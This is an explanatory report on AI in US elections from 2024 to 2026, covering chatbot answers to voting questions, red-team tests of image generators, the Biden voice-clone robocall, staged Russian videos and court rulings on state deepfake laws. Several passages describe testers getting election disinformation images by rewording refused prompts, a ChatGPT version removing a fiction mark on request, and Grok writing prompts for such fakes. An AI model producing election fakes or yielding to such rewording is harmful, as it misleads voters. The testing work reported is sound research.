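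Chatbots did much better at rejecting conspiracy theories. Between February and August 2026, Brennan Center researchers posed as people who believed that voting machines were rigged or that noncitizens were voting in large numbers, and pressed six chatbots to agree. Ahmed (2026) reported in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that all six consistently declined. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, reported a similar result. No model affirmed misleading claims more than 4% of the time, although Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedged replies to 22% of them and Gemini to 18%.

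The details were less reliable, and half of the responses in the Brennan Center's study contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Claude, for example, correctly explained why one bribed worker could not rig an election, but added that ballots are counted only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Norden told Hendrix that many of the broken links led to federal web pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

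The January 2024 test had already pointed to this pattern. The models did badly on polling places and registration rules, and the only question they all answered to every rater's satisfaction came from an imaginary voter who feared that the 2020 election had been stolen. Fact-checkers, courts and journalists have written about the 2020 claims at length, so the models have much more material on them than on this year's polling place in a particular zip code. Questions about a rumor that started an hour ago could be just as difficult, though Norden expected most new rumors to repeat old themes.

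### Fake election images, 2024 and 2026

Image generators had weaker safeguards. Soon after the Munich accord, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried 40 prompts on Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator. If a tool refused a plain request, the researchers reworded it, for example by describing a candidate instead of naming one. *Fake Image Factories*, the group's 2024 report, found that the tools produced election disinformation in 41% of cases. It also found that all four were particularly vulnerable to requests for fake evidence of fraud or voter intimidation, while only some produced misleading pictures of candidates.

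OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of Trump, Harris and three other politicians in the month before Election Day. But a rule against depicting real people does not block a picture of an invented election worker throwing away ballots. State deepfake laws have much the same imbalance.

In 2026 every tool the Brennan Center tested made convincing fakes, Ahmed wrote. One image showed a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, and another was a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. When the researchers asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for producing such material, most refused. Grok produced them, and at one point wrote that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities.

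Some refusals were easy to get around. The slower version of ChatGPT would make the memo only with a mark showing it was fictional, but the faster version removed the mark on request. Runway, a video and image tool, replaced the ballots in one scene with ordinary mail, and Gemini put the ballots back.

The researchers repeated the image tests on six generators in October 2026, weeks before the midterms. Only OpenAI had made real safety improvements, according to Ahmed and Doyle (2026) in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*. Its tool now answered the test requests with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April.

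Voters could not rely on chatbots to spot these fakes either. Most chatbots failed to identify AI-made images, including some they had generated themselves. A California law that took effect in August 2026 requires AI companies to put hidden labels in the images their tools produce. In October 2026, *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots did not check for these labels. Norden said that Gemini was the exception, and that its answers also noted when the hidden data was inconclusive.

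### OpenAI and Democracy Works, 2026

On May 27, 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with Democracy Works that changed how ChatGPT would handle voting questions for the midterms. Under the 2024 arrangement, ChatGPT had sent people to another site for the answer. Now it would show them registration deadlines, voting locations and other details itself, with links to official sources. The feature was running across the United States by October 20, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

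Democracy Works (2026) supplies the data, which it collects with help from state and local election officials and updates when rules or polling places change. This suits small offices because a county clerk who moves a polling place does not have to deal with every AI company separately. The data only covers elections in jurisdictions of more than 5,000 people, so a small township's own elections may be missing.

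State officials had a less direct part in this arrangement than in 2024. NASS's main role in OpenAI's plans was to receive briefings on cybersecurity tools, which the company was also offering to makers of voting systems. OpenAI also endorsed a bill in Congress that would have the EAC write voluntary guidelines on AI for election offices.

Voters and officials can report mistakes in the data to Democracy Works, which links each record to a page showing its source, according to its *Protecting Voters in the Era of Generative AI*. ChatGPT could still misstate a correct record in its answer. Neither organization's announcement sets a deadline for OpenAI to fix such an error or gives election officials a right to demand a fix.

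## The fakes of 2024 and how officials responded

On January 21, 2024, six days after OpenAI announced its arrangement with NASS, thousands of New Hampshire Democrats received a phone call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. The voice told them to "save your vote for the November election" and said that voting in Tuesday's presidential primary would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump. New Hampshire voters can vote in both elections. Prosecutors, regulators and phone companies handled nearly all of the response to the call. Election officials played a larger role that autumn, rebutting two fake videos, neither of which appears to have used AI.

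### Making and tracing the robocall

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged the calls in three days. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined him, and its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs the plan from his emails and texts. On Friday he asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that sends recorded calls, for a Sunday-night robocall. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed a script to a New Orleans street magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician used software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, and sent back two versions a little over an hour later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

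Kramer wanted the caller ID to show a New Hampshire number because people are more likely to answer a local call. Biden had not put his name on the primary ballot, and a committee was urging Democrats to write him in. Kramer looked up the committee's federal filings and used the phone number of its treasurer, Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Faking a caller ID is called spoofing. With Kramer's permission, Voice Broadcasting added a line telling people to call Sullivan's number to stop getting calls. By 7:12 on Sunday evening it had placed 9,581 calls.

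Confused voters began phoning Sullivan two minutes after the calls were due to start, and she reported the scheme to the state attorney general's office the next morning. That day, before Tuesday's primary, the office told voters to ignore the message and said that voting in the primary would not stop them from voting in November. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024) also asked people who had received the call to email the time, the caller's number and what they had heard.

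Two call-monitoring services, YouMail and Nomorobo, helped the attorney general's office identify the calls. The Industry Traceback Group, a phone industry body, then traced them back from one company to the next. This method works even when the caller ID is false, because each phone company knows which company or customer handed it the call. The trace led to Lingo Telecom, the first carrier, which named Life Corporation as its customer. Life named Voice Broadcasting, which had the same owners. Voice Broadcasting's client was Kramer, who had told the magician that nobody could trace a spoofed call.

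On February 6, sixteen days after the calls, the attorney general ordered Life to stop breaking the state's voter suppression law and demanded records from several companies, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024). The same day, the FCC told Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls and announced that if Lingo did not act within 48 hours, other phone companies could refuse its traffic. Two days later, the FCC confirmed that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the main federal robocall law, which requires consent for such calls. The public learned of Kramer's role on February 23, when the magician spoke to NBC News, and Kramer admitted it three days later.

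David Scanlan, New Hampshire's secretary of state, had a small role in the response. His office received complaints from voters and joined the attorney general and the governor in a public warning, according to *Testimony of David Scanlan, New Hampshire Secretary of State* (2024). The office could tell voters the rules, but it had no power to demand phone records or order a carrier to drop a customer. The warning reached voters quickly because reporters were already covering the primary.

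Nobody knows how many people stayed home because of the call. Scanlan noted that turnout was a record for a Democratic primary with a sitting president seeking another term. But a write-in campaign was also urging Democrats to vote, so turnout could have been high even if the call kept some people away.

### Fines, an acquittal and a default judgment

The robocall led to five legal proceedings.

| Who acted | Against whom | Main legal basis | Outcome |
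|---|---|---|---|
| FCC | Lingo Telecom | Rules on verifying caller ID | Settlement for $1 million, August 2024 |
| FCC | Kramer | Federal ban on harmful spoofing | $6 million fine, September 2024 |
| New Hampshire attorney general | Kramer | State laws on voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | Acquittal on all 22 charges, June 2025 |
| League of Women Voters and three voters | Life and Voice Broadcasting | Federal voting and robocall laws, state rules on political calls | Settlement requiring a plan to prevent similar calls, 2025 |
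| League of Women Voters and three voters | Kramer | The same laws | $7,500 for each voter and a nationwide injunction, November 2025 |

None of these cases relied on a deepfake law. New Hampshire had not yet passed one when the calls went out, and the FCC fined Kramer for the false caller ID. It fined him $1,000 for each of the 3,000 calls that investigators had verified, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. A human impersonator using the same spoofed number could have received the same fine. Scanlan likewise told senators that AI was "only a tool", though it troubled him how easily Kramer had used it. He also wanted the state's deepfake bill, which covered candidates, to protect election officials.

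In May 2024 a grand jury indicted Kramer on charges of felony voter suppression and misdemeanor impersonation of a candidate. At his June 2025 trial, he faced 11 counts of each. Kramer testified that he had meant the calls as a warning about AI. His lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the Democratic National Committee had not approved its date, and that the suppression law therefore did not apply. They also argued that Biden was not a candidate in the primary and that the message never gave his name. The defense called Scanlan as a witness and asked him how the national party had treated the primary (Litterst, *Secretary of State Scanlan testifies in trial of man accused*). The jury acquitted Kramer on all counts (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*).

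The League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan group that helps people register and vote, had sued Kramer in March 2024 with three people who received the call. He never appeared, so the court accepted the factual claims against him as true. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) found that he had broken the Voting Rights Act, the federal robocall law and two state laws. The magistrate judge tripled each voter's $2,500 in damages because Kramer had acted knowingly. His criminal acquittal did not prevent this, because a civil case requires less proof and this one involved different laws. A district judge approved the report on November 21.

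Though the League called the judgment a critical precedent, it is a weak one because no defense lawyer contested the claims. Courts disagree on whether private citizens can sue under the part of the Voting Rights Act that the League used, and the magistrate judge assumed they could without deciding the point. All three voters had also recognized the call as fake and voted anyway.

Insurance Journal (2025) reported that by December 2025, Kramer was refusing to pay either the voters or the FCC. The phone companies were easier to hold to account. Lingo agreed to pay and to check its customers more carefully, which could help prevent future fake calls. State deepfake laws mostly put the legal risk on the person who makes or posts a fake, and Kramer's case suggests that this person may be the hardest to collect from.

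The consent rule that covers AI voices may not last. In 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let political callers, including those using AI voices, ring cellphones without permission. Rouzer (2026) warned in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, written for the National Consumer Law Center, that approval could spread deepfakes of recognizable voices. Swenson reported in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* that the FCC was still considering the request on October 7, less than four weeks before the election.

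### Two staged videos, October 2024

On October 24, 2024, a video spread on X that seemed to show an election worker in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, opening mail ballots and tearing up those marked for Trump. The county elections board, made up of two Democrats and a Republican, declared it fake the same afternoon. The board had reported the video to the district attorney, the state and the FBI, according to Bucks County's *Board of Elections Issues Bipartisan Statement on Fake Ballot Video* (2024). WHYY's *Russian actors made fake video depicting mail-in ballots for Trump being destroyed* (2024) reported that the video was debunked less than three hours after it appeared.

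The county could respond quickly because it knew what its own envelopes looked like. Its envelopes are matte, while the ones in the video were glossy, and each real return envelope has a punched hole that lets workers see whether the inner secrecy envelope is there. In September the county had posted a video of its mail ballots, so anyone could make the comparison. The county Republican Party also said that no employee matched the person in the video and that nobody had opened any mail ballots yet. Trump's supporters probably trusted the party's statement more than they would have trusted another one from the county.

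Federal agencies said the next day that Russian actors had made the video. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, had already linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian operation that stages videos and spreads them through social media influencers and fake news sites. One clue was that the X account that first posted the video had also been the first to share another of the group's fakes.

The second video appeared on October 31. In the clip, which lasted about 20 seconds, a man said he had come from Haiti six months earlier, had voted for Kamala Harris in one Georgia county, and was on his way to vote in another. Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, called it fake that night. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that his staff looked up one of the driver's licenses in the video and found that it was not real. He asked Musk and the heads of other platforms to remove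 the video. X said the posts broke its rules and that it was acting on them, and Facebook added labels, according to Michigan Public's *Fake videos from Russian propagandists aim to raise tensions ahead of Election* (2024), but copies kept circulating.

On November 1, the FBI, CISA and ODNI, the office that coordinates American intelligence agencies, attributed the Georgia video to Russian actors, citing intelligence and Russia's earlier videos (ODNI, 2024). A state election office could show that a license was false, but it had no comparable means of finding out who was behind the video.

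The man who first posted the Georgia video on X lived in Massachusetts and had more than 650,000 followers. He told CNN that Simeon Boikov, a pro-Kremlin podcaster in Australia, had paid him $100 to post it, and the same amount about ten other times. Rosales and Murphy, in *A pro-Trump influencer says a Russian agent paid him $100*, give two figures for the post's views before he deleted it, more than half a million and more than 2.6 million.

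Two forensics experts found no sign of AI in either video. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, thought both were staged. He said the speaker in the Georgia video moved his eyes as if he were reading a script, and called the video a "cheap — and pretty lazy — fake" (Tuquero, 2024, *Video shows Haitians who claim they’re voting for Harris*). Siwei Lyu of the University at Buffalo knew of no publicly available AI model that could produce hand movements as believable as those in the ballot video (Tuquero, 2024, *Video doesn’t show election worker ripping ballots in a Pennsylvania county*).

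Much of the advice that states gave voters about deepfakes would not have helped with the Bucks County video. Someone looking for odd blinking or overly smooth skin would have seen an ordinary person on camera and might have thought the video was genuine. A labelling law would not have applied either, because the video was not made with AI. Checking with the county did work. Pennsylvania had hosted one of the Bipartisan Policy Center's exercises that May, but it is unclear whether anyone from Bucks County took part.

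### Counting the fakes

After the election, several groups tried to measure how much AI had contributed to false political content. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, reviewed 78 cases from *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), they judged that 39 involved no intent to deceive. For example, journalists in Venezuela had used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation, and a candidate with laryngitis had openly used a clone of his own voice.

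Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that for each deceptive case, hiring a photo editor, video editor or voice actor to make something similar without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also found that *WIRED* had listed one video as AI-made when it showed a hired actor. Their study is better evidence of what AI fakes were like than of how many there were, because the database contained only cases reporters had noticed and the researchers had to judge people's intentions.

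In May 2024 Sam Stockwell and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, reported signs of AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections held since January 2023 or due in 2024. In September they counted 16 viral AI fakes or pieces of AI-enabled disinformation in the British general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. Their November report, *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the result of the American election, which it attributed partly to a lack of data on how such content affects voters. It said AI material had still amplified other falsehoods and inflamed political debate.

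Meta had the most data, because it runs Facebook and Instagram. In *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (2024), it reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections, including those in the United States, India and Britain. The figure covers only what fact-checkers chose to examine, and an AI fake that nobody recognized as AI would be counted as ordinary misinformation. Meta did not publish the number of items behind it, and had an interest in reporting a low figure.

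All three counts would miss a cloned voice used in a private phone call. The New Hampshire robocall came to light because it reached thousands of people and gave them a real person's number to call. A single call to a county clerk in a colleague's voice might never appear in any database.

### Why there was no flood

One possible reason is that states had prepared. A campaign might have avoided making a deepfake because it feared a fine and bad publicity, and nobody would ever have heard about it. But Britain also had few viral AI fakes, and American state laws and exercises could not have caused that. A possible prison sentence for voter suppression also did not deter Kramer, who believed that nobody could trace him. Preparation probably did more to limit the damage from individual fakes, by helping officials answer quickly, than to reduce their number.

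Company safeguards could explain why fakes were scarce in several countries at once, because the same tools were available in all of them. In the month before the American election, Meta's image generator refused about 590,000 requests for pictures of Trump, Harris, Biden and the two vice-presidential candidates, more than twice the number OpenAI reported for ChatGPT. Many of those requests may have been jokes, and nobody knows how many users then tried another tool. Testers had often obtained election disinformation from popular image generators that spring, and the magician who cloned Biden's voice used an ordinary commercial product. The safeguards probably kept some images out of circulation, but anyone determined to make a fake had other ways to do it.

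There is more direct evidence that people did not need AI. Storm-1516 used actors and props for its ballot video, and influencers helped its videos reach millions of viewers. Kapoor and Narayanan cited an analysis by the News Literacy Project, an educational nonprofit, which found that cheap fakes, such as crudely edited or mislabeled footage, appeared about seven times as often as AI-generated content. This explanation is only partly reassuring. If Lyu was right, someone who wanted that ballot video in 2024 had to stage it because AI could not yet make it. By 2026, available tools could produce convincing fake images of ballot fraud on request, so people making similar fakes may choose AI over actors.

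Kapoor and Narayanan put more weight on demand. They argued that people mostly believe and share false claims that fit what they already think, and that such claims were never scarce, so more and better-made fakes would change little. The Georgia video fits this account, since it repeated existing rumors about immigrants voting and its first poster shared it without checking. Demand explains less about fakes that give false polling hours or deadlines, which nobody wants to believe. These fakes work because voters trust the person who seems to be speaking, as with the Biden call. The small number of them in 2024 may simply mean that few people tried.

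On this evidence, easier alternatives and existing demand probably explain most of the scarcity of AI fakes about fraud and candidates, and company safeguards explain a smaller part.

### Comparing states

No published study appears to have compared states that had laws and training in 2024 with states that did not. Such a comparison would be unlikely to settle what effect preparation had.

The first difficulty is the small number of cases. Suppose researchers found four serious AI fakes aimed at particular states, and all four targeted states among the 30 without a deepfake law. If the laws had no effect and each state was equally likely to be a target, this would still happen about 13% of the time, so the result would be weaker evidence for the laws than it looks.

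Arizona and Michigan had reason to train officials because their elections were close and bitterly disputed, which also made them attractive targets. A comparison of states could therefore find more fakes in the better-prepared ones even if the training worked. Researchers could try to adjust for this by comparing only closely contested states, but that would leave them with about seven states and even fewer cases.

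Fakes also spread easily across state borders. A Massachusetts man posted the Georgia video for a podcaster in Australia, and people across the United States saw it. AI companies applied their safeguards nationally, so voters in unprepared states had that protection too. A state that trains its staff to report suspicious calls will probably record more of them than a state that doesn't, even if both receive the same number.

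## Court rulings and federal moves against the state laws, 2024 to 2026

On October 2, 2024, a federal judge blocked California's ban on deceptive election deepfakes as a likely violation of free speech, 15 days after it took effect. Federal judges later ruled against laws in Hawaii and Montana for the same reason. Minnesota's law survived, but the judges there ruled on who could sue and how quickly the challengers had acted, and left the free-speech question open. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

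| Law | What the court did | Ground | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2839 (people who post deepfakes) | Blocked it in October 2024 and struck it down on August 29, 2025 | Free speech | The state cannot enforce it |
| California, AB 2655 (large platforms) | Struck it down on August 5, 2025 | Section 230 | The state cannot enforce it |
| Hawaii, Act 191 | Struck it down on January 30, 2026 | Free speech | The state cannot enforce it |
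| Montana, SB 25 | Blocked it for the time being on September 16, 2026 | Free speech | The state cannot enforce it against the two plaintiffs |
| Minnesota, *Kohls v. Ellison* | Refused to block it in January 2025, and an appeals court agreed in February 2026 | Standing and delay | The law remains in force |
| Minnesota, *X Corp. v. Ellison* | Dismissed the Section 230 claim in December 2025 | Standing | The free-speech claim is undecided |

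### The free-speech test

The First Amendment protects much false speech. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, and most of the justices agreed that a statement does not lose protection just because it is false. States can still punish some kinds of lies, mainly defamation and fraud, but those cases usually require proof that the lie harmed someone.

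Judges apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its topic or message. The state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest, meaning a goal important enough to justify limiting speech, and that it is narrowly tailored, meaning no less restrictive measure would achieve that goal. Laws about fake videos of candidates face this test because they restrict videos based on what they show. The judges in California, Hawaii and Montana all accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest, but each state lost on narrow tailoring.

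### The parody that ended California's ban

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", used an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice in a mock campaign advertisement. He labeled it a parody, but Elon Musk reposted it without the label. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded that manipulating a voice this way "should be illegal" (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). Kohls sued that September, and the satirical news site The Babylon Bee and another humorist later joined him.

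AB 2839 covered more of what election offices feared than most state laws do. Besides fakes of candidates, it covered fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in election results. John Mendez, a federal judge in California's Eastern District, struck down the whole law in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025).

Mendez found that the law favored some opinions over others, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. He found that it also favored some speakers, since candidates could post labeled fakes of themselves and broadcasters could air labeled fakes of anyone. California argued that the law resembled those against defamation and fraud. Mendez replied that it covered content merely "reasonably likely" to cause harm and let almost anyone who received a fake sue over it, even if the defendant had only reposted it.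 He thought this would invite malicious lawsuits.

On narrow tailoring, Mendez said California could rely on existing law, including defamation and privacy suits, and could fund public education or answer false content itself. The state's expert warned that deepfakes stick in people's minds and spread too quickly for corrections to catch up. An expert for the plaintiffs pointed to Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts, and to Grok, X's chatbot. Mendez held that California had not shown that such alternatives were unworkable.

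Grok had spread false ballot deadlines in July 2024, so it was a poor example. The ruling did not depend on Grok, though, because the state had the burden of proving that the alternatives would fail.

Mendez also rejected the label that AB 2839 required on satire. The label had to be so large that it would fill the screen in many videos, and he wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". California asked him to use the more lenient test that courts apply to campaign finance disclosures, such as statements of who paid for an advertisement. He refused because the label affected people making creative work. He concluded that the risks of deepfakes "cannot be quashed through censorship or legislative fiat" (Washington Times, 2025).

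California has another labeling law, AB 2355, which requires political committees to disclose when they have used AI to make or substantially alter an advertisement. WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media* lists the law but does not include it among those that courts have struck down. AB 2355 is probably easier to defend because committees already have to put disclosures on their advertisements.

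### Hawaii's law falls before the 2026 campaign

Hawaii's law applied from the first working day of February in each election year until the general election, about nine months. On January 30, 2026, three days before that year's period was due to begin, Judge Shanlyn Park barred the state from enforcing the law.

The Babylon Bee had sued with Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who wanted to post AI-made images of Governor Josh Green, including one of Trump endorsing him. Neither had faced prosecution, so the state argued that they lacked standing, which requires a plaintiff to show a real injury, or a credible threat of one, before a federal court will hear the case. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Park found the threat credible because state officials had never promised not to enforce the law against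 the plaintiffs, and because candidates and voter organizations could also sue. O'Brien did not have to break the law first, since keeping silent out of fear counts as an injury.

The state also argued that the law did not cover satire, because no reasonable viewer would believe it. Park answered that people had repeatedly mistaken the Bee's articles for real news, and that the law contained no exception for satire. She also saw a problem with enforcement, because the law covered fakes that helped a candidate as well as fakes that hurt one, but no candidate would sue over a fake that won them votes.

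The law allowed labeled deepfakes, but the label had to stay on screen for the whole video in letters at least as large as any other text. Park treated the label requirement as compelled speech, in which the state dictates a speaker's words, and applied strict scrutiny to it as well. *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, described the case as one about disclaimers. Calvert's *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026) called the ruling an important victory for satirists.

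Park relied heavily on voter education as the less restrictive alternative. The state's own expert agreed that people with better media literacy are more likely to spot a political deepfake, but said teaching those skills would take more resources than a ban. Park held that a state may not restrict speech to save money.

The evidence on education is weaker than this exchange suggests. New Mexico never measured whether its campaign helped anyone recognize a fake, and the general warnings that researchers tested made people doubt genuine videos. Those warnings were brief, and longer teaching may work better. But a state that loses its law on this reasoning would do better to explain its election safeguards than to issue another general warning.

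### Montana's mailers

Montana's 2025 law mainly requires labeling. In the 60 days before an election, AI-made advertisements meant to injure a candidate or deceive voters must carry a prescribed disclaimer. The dispute began with mailers from Accountability in State Government, a political committee run by a former Republican legislator, Dan Bartel. According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), one set criticized legislators for bills they had supported by showing them holding pride flags and wearing pronoun pins. Another criticized a candidate's support for a higher gas tax by showing the candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump. The institute, a nonprofit law firm, represents both the committee and Kohls.

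Three candidates complained to Montana's commissioner of political practices, who told the committee by letter that he was investigating. The committee and Bartel sued on May 6, 2026. The commissioner later said he would dismiss the complaints, but Judge Susan Watters decided this did not end the case. On September 16 she ruled that the law was probably unconstitutional, for much the same reasons as the judges in California and Hawaii. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reported that the blocked measure was a disclaimer rule.

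Her order protects only the plaintiffs. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, Watters cited *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision that limits how far federal judges can extend an order beyond the people who sued. She issued the order 48 days before the general election, and *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reported that it cleared the way for the advertising Bartel and the committee had planned for legislative races. Another committee sending the same mailers would still have needed the disclaimer or its own court order.

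This makes the ruling much narrower than those in California and Hawaii. It is also preliminary. Watters judged which side would probably win but has not yet made a final decision.

### Section 230 and the duty on platforms

AB 2655 would have made large online platforms take down certain candidate deepfakes that users reported close to an election. Mendez struck it down on August 5, 2025, under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which says that an online service is not the publisher of what its users post. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, so a state cannot punish a platform for leaving up a user's video if Section 230 protects that decision. The Washington Stand, a conservative outlet, noted that Mendez did not decide whether AB 2655 violated free speech.

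To fix such a law, a state would therefore have to find a duty it can impose on platforms without treating them as publishers, or persuade Congress to change Section 230. A better definition of a deepfake would not be enough. Section 230 does not protect the person who made the video, which is one reason state laws mostly target makers and posters. Those people can be anonymous or abroad, as the makers of Storm-1516's videos were in 2024.

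### Minnesota's law survives without a ruling on free speech

Kohls also sued Minnesota in September 2024, along with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative. On January 10, 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino refused to block Minnesota's law, even though it bans certain deepfakes that carry a label and has no exception for parody.

She decided that Kohls lacked standing because he had not shown that the law applied to him. It covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe, and he had labeled his videos as parody. States United's *Kohls v. Ellison* describes this as a holding that the law does not reach clearly unbelievable content such as parody. The organization is helping Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, defend the law on appeal, free of charge.

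In California, Mendez took nearly the opposite view of the same Harris video. California had conceded that some voters might have thought the video was real, and he ruled that its law covered Kohls. The two laws differ in wording, but a state clearly does better in court if it can say from the start that its law does not cover labeled parody. Hawaii made a similar argument and lost, partly because its officials would not rule out enforcing its law against the plaintiffs.

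Franson did have standing, because she had shared Musk's unlabeled copy of the video. But she had voted for the law in 2023 and waited 16 months to challenge it. Provinzino denied her request for an urgent order because people seeking one have to act quickly. The US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit agreed on February 9, 2026, writing that the delay undercut the required "sense of urgency," according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

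One of the state's two expert declarations, by the academic Jeff Hancock, cited a journal article that did not exist. He had used ChatGPT to help prepare the document and had missed the invented reference. Provinzino threw out the declaration, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), and reminded the attorney general's office of its duty to check what it files. The exclusion did not affect the outcome, because she never reached the question the declaration addressed, whether counter-speech can defeat deepfakes.

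The Eighth Circuit later declined to rehear the appeal. The case was then on hold for possible coordination with a lawsuit that X filed against the same law in 2025.

X argued that Minnesota's law violated the First Amendment and Section 230. In July 2025 the court paused the constitutional claims until the Eighth Circuit had ruled on Kohls's appeal, but let the Section 230 claim go ahead, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). Judge Provinzino dismissed that claim on December 2 in a ruling that did not address free speech, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

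The judge dismissed the Section 230 claim because X had not shown that the law would harm it, according to FindLaw. She thought that merely hosting users' posts was unlikely to give X the knowledge and intent the law requires. Whether Section 230 overrides Minnesota's law therefore remains undecided.

X then amended its complaint. By September 2026 Ellison was asking the judge to dismiss the new version too, arguing that X still faced no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. The more firmly Minnesota makes this argument, the less its law can do about X, where many election fakes spread.

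No federal appeals court appears to have decided whether a state can ban election deepfakes or require labels on them. The California, Hawaii and Montana judges all sit in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, and had to follow its precedents. These include a 2024 decision that applies strict scrutiny even to transparency rules if they compel speech other than product advertising. Judges in other circuits need not follow those precedents, so labeling laws in Arizona, Oregon, Idaho, Nevada and Washington, which are also in the Ninth Circuit, look more vulnerable than those in New York or Florida.

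### Laws that might survive

States have two good replies to these rulings. One is to ban only lies about when, where and how to vote. Mendez suggested this as a narrower version of AB 2839, which could cover statements a court can easily show to be false. In a 2018 case about political clothing at Minnesota polling places, the Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt states could prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. The plaintiffs in Hawaii argued that the state already had such a law, an election fraud statute that bans knowingly publishing false information about the time, date, place or means of voting. Park found that the state had not shown its existing laws to be inadequate.

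A ban of this kind suits election offices because they have the correct polling hours and can show within minutes that a claim is false, and nobody has to decide whether a video is satire. It would not cover the staged video of torn ballots in Bucks County, which misrepresented what election workers had done, or a chatbot that gives a wrong deadline by mistake. Even a clear case can fail, as when a New Hampshire jury acquitted Steve Kramer. Still, this type of election deepfake law has the best chance in court, and none of the judges questioned it.

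The other response is to require a label without banning anything. Supporters can point to *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that freed corporations to spend money on elections but upheld rules requiring election advertisements to say who paid for them. A label that says "AI made this" seems to give voters a similar kind of information.

This reply has done badly in court so far. Mendez rejected the comparison with campaign finance, Park treated Hawaii's label as compelled speech, and Watters blocked a law whose main requirement was a disclaimer. But the labels in California and Hawaii were unusually intrusive, and Hawaii made no exception for satire. A short notice on paid campaign advertisements, with an exception for satire, would avoid most of the judges' objections. Arizona's "clear and conspicuous" standard is closer to this than Colorado's detailed rules on size and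 wording. If a court applies strict scrutiny to every compelled label, however, even a short one could be struck down, because the state would have to prove that voter education and corrections could not achieve the same result.

### Congress and the ten-year moratorium

Federal law can also directly override, or preempt, state deepfake laws. In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into H.R. 1, the budget package known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The ban, as NCSL's Adam Kuckuk summarized it for Utah legislators, would have stopped states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting or regulating" AI models, except laws that removed legal obstacles to AI or made it easier to use.

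Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* warned that the proposal would take away states' power to enforce safeguards just as half of them had adopted election deepfake laws. It is less certain that the proposal would have reached those laws. A rule that punishes someone for posting an unlabeled video regulates that person's conduct more than it regulates an AI model, and a state could have argued this in court. A defendant would have answered that the rule applies only because AI made the video. Laws that do not mention AI, such as Wisconsin's 1973 ban on false statements about candidates, would have been safer.

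The version the House passed on May 22 also exempted provisions that carry criminal penalties. That would have left states that rely only on civil penalties more exposed while protecting the Texas and Minnesota bans, which are among the harshest of the state laws and the hardest to defend under the First Amendment.

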